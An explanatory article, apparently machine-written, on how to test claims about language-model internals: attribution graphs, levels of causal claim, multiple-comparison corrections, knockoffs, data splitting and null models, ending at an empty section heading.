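# Testing predictions about the internals of AI models before they are independently confirmed

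## What is a prediction about a model's internals, and what would confirm it?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design the process that trains a language model, but they do not write the computation that the trained model performs. That computation depends on the model's parameters, often many billions of them, which are set during training. Interpretability researchers search the trained network for structure they can describe, such as an internal state that represents deception or a small group of components that together compute an answer.

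Such descriptions can look convincing and be wrong. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, treat every description of a component as a hypothesis until it has been tested, and they regret how commonly the field has mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They judge a description by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. On this view, "this component detects deception" is itself a prediction about what the network will do in conditions that nobody has tried yet.

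### The objects and the tools

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Attention layers, which are made up of attention heads, move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

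A single neuron, meaning one entry of an activation, often responds to several unrelated things, so reading activations one neuron at a time works badly. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the directions overlap, but the overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at once. A feature is a direction or unit that someone claims represents something, such as a topic or an intention.

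To find features, researchers most often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations accurately from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training does not reward entries that a person can understand. A person or another model names each entry afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the name can describe something that only correlates with what the entry does. The rebuilding is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

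To build a probe, a researcher starts with a property, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request, labels a set of examples for it, and trains a simple classifier or regression to predict it from the model's activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour.

In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation or a weight to see whether the output changes as predicted. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. For example, a researcher might run the model on "the capital of France is", insert an activation from "the capital of Italy is", and measure how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Steering adds a feature's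 direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way.

### From Dallas to Austin

An example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how these pieces combine into a prediction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model's output was "Austin". It could have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Both processes would give the same answer, so the output alone cannot show which process produced it.

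Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of a single run in which the nodes are features and the edges are the effects of one feature on another. They computed it on a substitute for Haiku. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how the substitute is built. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each of its features reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" made of parts that are easier to read. The weight of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is *A* = *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active *s* is on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection from *s* to *t*.

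The replacement model only roughly reproduces the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a set of prompts that excluded the easy cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term for whatever the transcoder misses and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly, by construction. Ameisen and colleagues caution that identical output does not guarantee an identical mechanism. It therefore does not establish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the computation the model actually performs.

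For the Dallas prompt, the graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from "Texas" and "capital" features together to "say Austin". It also had a shortcut to the answer alongside this path. The graph describes only the substitute. The prediction about Haiku is that if its answer passes through a Texas step, replacing Texas with another state at that step should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found the corresponding "California" features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

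How much this result should count depends on a ratio:

P(result | the claim is true) ÷ P(result | the claim is false)

Almost any crude change to a network's activations changes its output, so a changed answer would be weak evidence, since it is likely whether or not the prediction is right. A change to Sacramento specifically is much less likely unless something at the place where the researchers intervened represents the state. The test is also partly independent of the graph, because the manipulated features belong to the transcoder but the answer came from the original model. Šekrst and Geld observe that a substitute that misrepresented the original model would tend to predict effects that then fail to appear. They judge that this leaves the problem "reduced and not removed", since the manipulated features are still the transcoder's.

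Lindsey and colleagues add two cautions. Their procedure holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on features before that layer agrees with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to the model's actual output. They also got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The Dallas case is good evidence that one mechanism operates on one prompt, but we can infer little from it about how often attribution graphs are right.

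### Levels of claim

The statement "Haiku has a Texas feature that it uses to find the capital" contains several claims that need different evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate these claims by drawing on neuroscience, where researchers faced the same difficulties earlier. They first warn that results depend on how one measures. Activation patching, for example, can give different results when the researcher changes how the prompt is corrupted or how the output is scored. They also warn that the choice of object (neuron, feature, circuit, or whole population of neurons) is itself a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, experimenters could still decode a task's variables from the population after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for them.

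**The information is present.** This prediction is confirmed if somebody can decode the property from activations on new examples. The Texas features were active on the Dallas prompt, which meets this standard, but the standard is low. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

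To test a prediction that the model uses a piece of information, the researcher has to remove or change that information and check whether the model's later processing or output changes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals.

**The component plays a stated role.** A component's effect on the output is compatible with many accounts of what it does, and the rest of the network may partly compensate when the component is changed. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the operation and derive from it where and when an effect should appear, and which quantities should change or stay the same. For example, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku finished the couplet with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features active at the line break, before the second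 line had begun, although they had expected the model to pick a rhyme only on reaching the last word. When they steered away from "rabbit" and towards "green", the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. We would expect that timing if the model planned its rhyme there, but not if steering just gave it a general push towards certain words. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies a similar standard to attention heads. Even if a head matters to behaviour, carries decodable information and shows reversible effects under ablation, that is not enough to establish what it means.

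**A prediction can state how the parts depend on one another.** Confirming it usually takes several interventions with contrasting results. Hu and colleagues studied mice that were holding a planned movement in mind. When the experimenters silenced the relevant region in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Each side could evidently keep the plan and restore it to the other. The Dallas case provides a more modest example. Suppressing "Dallas" left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, while suppressing "capital" weakened them and left "Texas" largely unchanged. We would expect these results if two paths meet at the answer.

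**The account holds elsewhere**, on other prompts, in other training runs or in other models. The part that carries over may be more abstract than the original finding, such as an algorithm that different components carry out. The Dallas example provides little evidence of this kind. The Oakland prompt gave a matching graph, but when Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places that are not US states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention. They suspect that such features fit the circuit less naturally.

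### When the claim outruns the evidence

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) grade claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The ladder has three rungs: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

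Their worked example is refusal. Let *h* be the activation at some layer and *y* whether the model refuses. If *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*), then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal. If the researcher sets the activation to a new value *h′* and *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h′*)) differs from *p*(*y*), then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals). The counterfactual question takes a single prompt that the model complied with and asks what change to the activation would have made it refuse. Such questions are easier to test in a network than in a hospital patient because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, but the researcher must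 still decide what to hold fixed the second time. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, freeze the attention patterns, and so leave out any effect that would have travelled through them.

Evidence on the right rung may still fit more than one explanation. A question is identifiable when the possible evidence singles out one explanation, ignoring differences that researchers have agreed don't matter. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Patching often leaves a similar ambiguity. It can show that changing a set of components is enough to shift the output, but calling that set "the circuit" suggests that changing any other set would not have been enough, which the experiment didn't test.

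Joshi and colleagues measured how common such slippage is by comparing the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5 per cent used language that can be read as stronger than the evidence, and 12.4 per cent were two rungs too high, typically where a probe had succeeded and the paper said that the model "encodes" something. It seems safe to accept that the mismatch is common, but the exact figure deserves little trust. A language model did the main coding under human supervision, and when seven models applied the same codebook, the share they marked as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The result also depends heavily on how single verbs are classified. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, while the checklist for practitioners at the end of the same paper files "X encodes Y" under association. Joshi and colleagues warn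 against taking the result as a sign that the papers' findings are unreliable, since it measures only how readers could interpret the wording.

### What makes a test independent

A screen is a low-compute search over many components that returns candidates. A confirmation test then checks a candidate using data, a method or people that played no part in finding it. The test's independence depends on which of four things have changed since the discovery.

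New data guard against a description that fits only the quirks of the examples that suggested it. A new method guards against artefacts of the old one. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often validate a description by describing the component again in a different way, and return to an earlier step if the two descriptions disagree. A newly trained network guards against accidents of one training run. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, the researchers chose three random seeds for replication before training anything on them, trained the networks with identical settings, and did not examine them until the replication. A new team guards against the effects of the many small decisions about prompts, labels and stopping points that one group tends to make in the same way each time.

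These checks do not substitute for one another. Joshi and colleagues imagine a feature that someone has labelled "honesty" using examples in which the honest texts were also the formal ones. If the feature actually tracks formality, retraining the network will not expose the mistake, and neither will a second laboratory that uses the same examples. Only data in which honesty and formality vary independently can expose it. Similarly, a new team that uses the old transcoder inherits its errors.

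By this standard the Dallas test was partly independent. The California features came from a new prompt, and the answer came from the original model. But the swap took place on the prompt that had produced the hypothesis, the features came from the substitute model, and the network and the team were the same throughout.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Timing also matters, because the observations that suggest a hypothesis cannot also test it. The researcher chose the hypothesis to fit them. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) takes this distinction between suggesting and testing a hypothesis from the literature on preregistration, the practice of recording predictions and analyses before seeing the data. Someone who may choose the layer, the strength of the intervention, the prompts and the measure of success after seeing the results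 has many chances to find a combination that works. As the appendix to *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) says, "measure enough things and something will look like steering." A favourable result then becomes likely even if the claim is false, and the ratio given earlier falls towards one.

Lindsey and colleagues partly addressed this worry by settling their labels and groupings of features before they measured the effect of any intervention. They seem less likely to have fixed the strength of the interventions in advance, since they remark that some swaps needed a stronger one before the output changed. In a worked example on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues chose for each group of features the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the answer. This is a sensible way to find where a group acts, but it makes the size of the effect a best case.

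Some later studies leave less room to adjust a prediction after seeing the result. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* used a short document for each model to fix the data split, the layers, the method for computing the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. The researchers committed these documents to git, which records the order of changes, before they computed any result on the held-out data. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports fourteen predictions fixed in advance, each with a stated degree of confidence. Seven held, four failed and three split. When the researchers later revised their plan, they kept the verdict they had already reached and set rules only for experiments they had not yet run. The four failures make the seven successes more believable because they show that the predictions could fail.

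An experiment can fail to answer its question, and a good plan provides for that. *Natural Ungrokking* has a separate category, counted as neither pass nor failure, for predictions that could not be scored because an instrument or intervention failed its own validity check. In the preliminary work for *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, the researchers stopped before a planned causal stage because the results did not pass their behavioural screen.

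Fixing a prediction in advance does not help much if a rival explanation predicts the same thing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might choose grammatical gender from a direct representation of gender or from the profession mentioned in the sentence. Both explanations are reproducible, and deciding between them requires text unlike the original data, on which they predict different translations.

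## Why does searching thousands of components produce so many false findings?

Most predictions about a model's internals come from a search. For example, a researcher who wants to know which features of a sparse autoencoder respond to sentiment scores every feature in the dictionary, often tens of thousands, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If each feature has even a small chance of scoring well by luck, a large enough search will find some that do. Neuroscientists had the same problem earlier with brain scans, and their best-known demonstration of it was a scan of a dead fish.

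### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon into a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and neuroscientists use blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, with periods of rest in between, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They then tested whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels was higher during the photographs than during rest.

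They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. A p-value below 0.001 means that noise alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels met both criteria. One cluster, of 81 cubic millimetres, was inside the brain cavity, and Bennett and colleagues' later journal article describes a smaller one in the spinal column. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 per cent.

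With 8,064 tests at a threshold of one in a thousand, we should expect about eight voxels to pass by chance. Sixteen is not surprising either, because noise in neighbouring voxels tends to move together, partly because the software smooths the image. False positives therefore come in clumps, and their number varies a lot from scan to scan. The clumping also weakens the rule that active voxels must form a group. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which pure noise almost always produced active clusters at a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum cluster size of ten voxels. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass the salmon study's threshold by chance.

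All the major fMRI software could already correct for multiple tests, but many researchers did not use this feature. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of the 260 relevant studies published in 2008 had made the correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had.

### Precision when true findings are rare

Everything the scanner found in the salmon was false because there was nothing to find. A search through a trained language model normally returns a mixture, and the researcher wants to know its precision, the share of the findings that are true. Precision depends on three quantities. The base rate, π, is the share of the searched components for which the claim is true. Power is the probability that a true one passes the test. The significance threshold, α, is the probability that a false one passes. Then:

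precision = (π × power) ÷ (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

The numerator is the fraction of all components that are true and pass. The denominator adds those that are false and pass anyway.

In an invented example, an SAE has 32,000 features, 50 of which matter for some behaviour. A researcher screens every feature using a test with 80 per cent power and a threshold of 0.05. The screen returns 40 of the 50 real features, but also 5 per cent of the other 31,950, which is about 1,600. The researcher then runs a confirmation test with the same power and threshold on every feature the screen returned, and another on those that pass the first.

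| Stage | Real features left | False ones left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 50 | 31,950 | 0.16% |
| After the screen | 40 | about 1,600 | 2.4% |
| After one confirmation test | 32 | about 80 | 29% |
| After a second | about 26 | about 4 | 86.5% |

The precision of 2.4 per cent results from the low starting odds in the search, not from a bad test. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a claim is true by power ÷ α, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 here, the same ratio as in the Dallas example. In the search, the odds start at about 1 to 639, so passing raises them only to about 1 to 40. If a researcher instead tests one feature, chosen in advance for good reasons, and thinks the claim has an even chance of being true, the test has a precision of 94 per cent.

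Each extra test also discards a fifth of the remaining real features, and by the last row of the table almost half of the real features are gone. The base rate is also a guess, because nobody knows how many features matter for a behaviour before finding them. If 500 features mattered rather than 50, the precision of the first screen would be 20 per cent.

### When the tests share an error

The last two rows of the table assume that a false feature that has passed one test is no more likely than any other false feature to pass the next. This is a strong assumption. It is reasonable if false features pass because of random noise and each test uses fresh data, but it fails if they pass because of a confound, which is something correlated with the property of interest that the test cannot distinguish from it.

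Suppose that 200 of the irrelevant features respond to the length of a text, and that length is correlated with the researcher's label in all the data. These features pass each test as often as the real ones. After all three tests, about 132 features survive and 26 of them are real, so precision is about 19 per cent instead of 86.5. More tests of the same kind cannot raise it above 20 per cent, because the 50 real features and the 200 confounded ones pass at the same rate.

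*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias. The method gives a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, labels an answer unfair if it picks one group and fair if it declines to, and scores each head separately on the two sets of answers. Declining takes more words than picking a group, so Alam suspected that the scores measured the length of the answer. The evidence looked overwhelming. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the map of fairness scores across heads had a correlation of −0.95 with a map built from length alone, and four further checks supported the same explanation.

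All of these analyses used answers in which length and label were almost inseparable. Alam put the same questions to the model with instructions to either explain at length or answer in one short sentence, which produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. Among the short answers, length explained 1 per cent of the variance in the score, but short answers don't differ much in length, so this weak correlation is less decisive than Alam suggests. The correlation also changed sign between prompts, from −0.68 when the model answered directly to +0.22 when it reasoned step by step, which is more telling. The choice of prompt explained 64 per cent of the variance, more than length and label combined.

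So the suspected confound was a false finding, even though five analyses had supported it. Their agreement added little evidence, because any cause that varied with length in those answers would have produced the same five results. The new experiment also did not show that the heads measure bias. For a given prompt, the unfair answers were almost exactly the ones that named a protected group, so the heads could have been responding to either the unfairness or the words naming the group.

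### Correcting for the number of tests

Statisticians have two standard ways of dealing with chance findings in a large search. They control different things.

The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of making even one false finding, known as the family-wise error rate. To keep this rate to at most 5 per cent, the researcher divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each one. This works whether or not the tests are independent, because the probability of at least one false finding is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each test, and that sum is at most 0.05. For 32,000 features, the threshold is about 0.0000016. Many real features will fail to reach it, especially when the features are correlated and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

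The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts that some findings will be false and limits the false discovery rate, their expected share among all findings. The researcher chooses a rate *q*, such as 10 per cent, and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank *k* the limit *k* × *q* ÷ *m*, so that the limits rise with rank.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no greater than its limit.
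4. Accept that feature and every feature ranked before it.

Suppose ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.041 and 0.048, with the other five above 0.2. For *q* = 0.10, the first five limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is above its limit, but the fifth is below its own, so the researcher accepts all five. With a Bonferroni correction at the same 10 per cent, the threshold would be 0.01 for every feature, and the researcher would accept two.

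The limits rise because more false findings are allowed when more features pass. At most about *m* × *t* features should pass a threshold *t* by chance. If *k* features pass in total, the estimated false share is *m* × *t* ÷ *k*, which is at most *q* when *t* is no greater than *k* × *q* ÷ *m*. In the illustrative search, a false discovery rate of 10 per cent allows about four false findings alongside 40 real ones, so the threshold can be about 0.00014. This is far stricter than 0.05 but about 90 times more lenient than the Bonferroni threshold. The search still yields 40 real findings only if the real features' effects are strong enough to pass the new threshold 80 per cent of the time.

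The procedure keeps the average share of false findings at or below *q* when the tests are independent or have some common kinds of dependence, but a particular list of findings can have a higher share. It also assumes the p-values are valid. If a researcher treats a hundred tokens from one document as a hundred independent observations, the p-values will be too small even before the correction is applied. A confounded feature has a real correlation with the label, so no correction for chance will remove it from the list.

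*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that searches SAE features without human guidance. For each group of prompts, such as prompts in Spanish, the system tests whether each feature is more active inside the group than outside it, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across features. It also requires a minimum effect size, because a tiny difference can be statistically significant when there are enough prompts. The system deliberately retrieves many candidates, and a language model then judges them and keeps between 0.2 and 4.0 per cent. Evidently, most measurable differences in activation do not identify a feature worth reporting.

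*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the salmon result in a language model. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then tested for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Without correction, some of these correlations passed the 0.05 threshold. The researchers call this the easy case because they do not expect the correlations to remain significant after either correction. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but also appear in untrained networks, and these need a different kind of comparison.

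### Knockoffs

The features of a sparse autoencoder are often correlated. One feature may track sentiment only because it tends to be active alongside another that does, and testing each feature separately will flag both. Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, address this by comparing each feature with a fake copy of itself.

The researcher builds the copies from the features without using the labels, so a copy adds no information about the label beyond what the real features contain. Swapping a copy with its original must leave the statistical pattern of the whole set unchanged. In particular, the copy must have the same correlations with the other features as the original.

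The researcher next fits one model that predicts the label from all the originals and copies together. Each feature *j* gets a score, *W*ⱼ, equal to the weight that the model gives to the original minus the weight it gives to the copy, ignoring signs. A useful feature should beat its copy and score well above zero. If a feature adds nothing, the contest is a coin toss, and its score is as likely to be −0.3 as +0.3. The number of scores at or below −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have scored *t* or more. The researcher takes the smallest *t* for which

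(1 + number of scores at or below −*t*) ÷ (number of scores at or above *t*) ≤ *q*

and accepts every feature that scores at least *t*. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025), Enkhbayar applied this method to SAE features, by his account for the first time. The model was Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and the task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences from a standard dataset. The SAE had 32,768 features at layer 3. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, built a copy of each, and set the target false discovery rate at 10 per cent. The method selected 129 of the 512 features (25.2 per cent).

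Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of highly active features carry information about the task and that the remaining 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because controlling the false discovery rate limits errors among the selected features but doesn't measure how many real ones the method missed. The competition also tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, so a feature that does track sentiment can lose if several others carry the same information. Enkhbayar also describes the features with strongly negative scores as misleading for the task, but useless features are expected to produce negative scores under this method, and its error estimate depends on those scores.

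The guarantee holds if the copies match the distribution of the real features, but Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so most of their values are zero. Enkhbayar claims at one point that the method's control of false discoveries does not assume normality, but the paper's abstract makes the guarantee depend on the Gaussian approximation. The reported results do not show how far the true error rate is from 10 per cent.

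The study covers one layer of one model and uses one random seed. Because the copies are random, another draw might have selected a somewhat different set of features. The pre-filter removed more than 98 per cent of the features before the test, including any that were rarely active but informative. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4 per cent was measured on the sentences it was trained on. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method finds features associated with the label, which the model may not use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) makes the same point about such selection methods in general, explaining that controlling selection errors does not test the effect of an intervention.

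### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Suppose a researcher searches 32,000 features for correlation with a deception label on 300 prompts, and none of them has any real connection to it. The estimated correlations will scatter around zero with a typical error of about 0.06. If the features are independent, the highest will be around 0.24. If the researcher reported only that result, as "feature 17,204 correlates with deception at 0.24", it would look solid. On 300 new prompts, the same feature would score near zero.

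Selection also distorts the results for real features, though less dramatically. Every measured effect is the true effect plus some noise. A researcher who chooses the highest measurements favours features whose measurements were raised by noise, so the chosen effects are on average overestimates. Bennett and colleagues call this the non-independence error and distinguish it from the problem of multiple comparisons. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the number of false features on the list but doesn't make the estimates for the true ones any less inflated. A stricter threshold can increase the inflation, because a feature then needs more upward noise to pass.

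This problem was widespread in neuroscience. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* describes a study that found "voodoo correlations" in many social neuroscience papers, and a US National Institute of Mental Health analysis that found unintended biases in almost half of the brain-imaging studies it examined from well-known journals.

Using new data does not fully remove the circularity if the measure of success stays the same. Alam notes that Yang and colleagues, in a 2023 study of bias in attention heads, chose heads by their influence on one bias metric. They recognised that evaluating the heads with that metric would be circular, so they also used another one. Alam found that later work in the same line had not adopted this check.

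### Undisclosed choices

The after-the-fact choices that preregistration guards against are also a small search. Five layers, two metrics and two prompt sets give 20 combinations. If the claim is false and the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one passes a threshold of 0.05 is 64 per cent. Real combinations overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. At 64 per cent, a pass would multiply the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.6, instead of 16, even if the test never missed a true claim. Readers who see only the successful combination cannot correct for the others that were tried.

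This can happen without the researcher being dishonest or even aware of it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) borrows the idea of a "garden of forking paths" from psychology, in which each choice is defensible but the researcher might have chosen differently if the data had looked different. In experiments on AI systems, the options for prompt, model, sampling settings and metric multiply, and many of these choices have no principled default.

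Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can affect the circuits researchers find. He tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often used in circuit research, on a standard task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something. He varied seven settings of the circuit-finding tool, such as how it removes components, corrupts prompts and measures success. He used only values from published implementations and recorded the plan before the main run. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers perform the task and how large the circuit is.

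Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) was that the behaviour came from a large circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next (28.5 per cent) was that it came from a small one mostly in the late layers. The choice of metric mattered most, but using the same metric reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. Changing the random seed made almost no difference, so getting the same answer with new seeds does not test the choices that affect the result.

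The figure of 73.2 per cent overstates the disagreement about where the behaviour is located, because two statements count as different even if they disagree only about the circuit's size. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared circuits of equal size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. These results come from one old model and one task, and researchers do not pick their settings at random from a grid. But the results give a sense of how much room researchers have to reach a preferred answer by defensible steps.

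How outputs are scored can also create a false finding. When Alam ablated one set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of unfair answers appeared to fall by 0.127. But 31 per cent of the outputs had become impossible to classify, and Alam attributes the apparent improvement to this damage. A rule excluding any condition with more than 20 per cent unclassifiable output removed this condition from the results. The choice of comparison also matters. Across Alam's random sets of heads, the unfairness rate after ablation ranged from 0.641 to 1.000, so the chosen heads could have looked either effective or useless if compared with only one random set.

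### Separate data for discovery and confirmation

Researchers who select candidates on the same data they use to test them get inflated effects. The standard remedy is to split the data into a discovery part and a confirmation part before looking at any of it. Researchers can search the discovery part freely, with a lenient threshold. They then write down the candidates, the meaning and direction of effect claimed for each, and the test, and run that test on the confirmation part.

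The noise that put a false feature on the list is absent from the new data, so the feature's chance of passing goes back to α. The researcher also has fewer tests to correct for. With 1,600 candidates instead of 32,000 features, the Bonferroni threshold becomes twenty times more lenient, and with a shortlist of 20 it is 0.0025. Bennett and colleagues mention this split-half design as one of the few cases where a lenient first threshold is acceptable. Because the confirmation data played no part in choosing the candidates, the new estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, provided the researcher reports all of them. Reporting only those that pass brings back some of the inflation.

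Splitting the data leaves less for each stage, which lowers the statistical power of both. This was a serious problem in neuroscience, where scans were expensive and samples were small. It is usually less serious for language models, because researchers can often write or generate more prompts.

Several recent studies of model internals select features on one set of data and test them on another. Guo and colleagues selected their SAE features on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of interventions on 1,755 others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits its data 60/20/20 between training the SAE, assigning a concept to each feature, and testing whether ablating the feature harms the prediction of that concept in particular. The researchers took the 150 features most strongly linked to a concept in each of four settings. Ablation supported the link for 45 per cent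 of the features they could evaluate, and for 0.5 per cent of control features matched for activity. The low rate among controls suggests that the test seldom passes a feature that has no real link to the concept. This false-positive rate is the α in the precision formula.

Outside language models, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a particle physics network, selects the most informative features on a discovery split and scores them on held-out events. It labels features that show an association "candidate", those that survive validation and matched controls "validated", and only those that also pass intervention tests "causal".

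The data used to select components must be independent of the data used to test them. Splitting tokens at random puts neighbouring tokens from the same sentence on both sides of the split, and their activations are often very similar. Prompts built from one template cause the same problem. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of attention heads during training, therefore keeps names and sentence templates separate as well as prompts. It selects its heads in three stages on different prompts and freezes the set before measuring any effect it reports.

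Using separate data does not help with a confound that is present in both the search data and the confirmation data, as length was in all of Alam's original answers. It helps with undisclosed choices only if the researcher chooses the layer, metric and prompts before looking at the confirmation data. If the researcher gets a disappointing result, changes the metric and tests again on the same confirmation data, those data have become part of the search.

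This rule is harder to keep when an AI agent runs the search, because an agent that has read earlier outputs can adapt the next test to them. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes DISCO, a system that looks for unusual behaviours of a model rather than features inside it. DISCO divides each round between agents that do not share a memory. One agent picks a hypothesis, starting with a cleared history and never seeing the model's outputs. Another chooses the statistical test when a hypothesis first comes up, before any query for it exists, and the system keeps that test in every later round. A separate call to a language model then writes the queries, given the hypothesis and the earlier queries but none of the answers.

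## Would the method report the same finding in an untrained network?

A finding can replicate on new data even if it doesn't depend on anything the network learned. For example, a probe that predicts sentiment from activations may be relying on input words such as "awful", and even an untrained network carries information about those words from layer to layer. The probe would still work on new sentences that contain such words. To catch this error, a researcher applies the same method to a null model, which is a version of the network, labels or features that lacks the claimed mechanism. If the method reports the same finding there, the finding is not evidence for the mechanism.

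Neuroscientists have to use whatever null models they can find. The dead salmon was a good one for the scanner's software, but nobody can remove everything a living human brain has learned. Researchers can easily do this with a neural network. They copy the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers), replace the learned weights with random numbers, and run the same text through the copy. The copy needs no training, so repeating a method that only reads activations on a hundred copies takes little compute.

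### Saliency maps and control tasks

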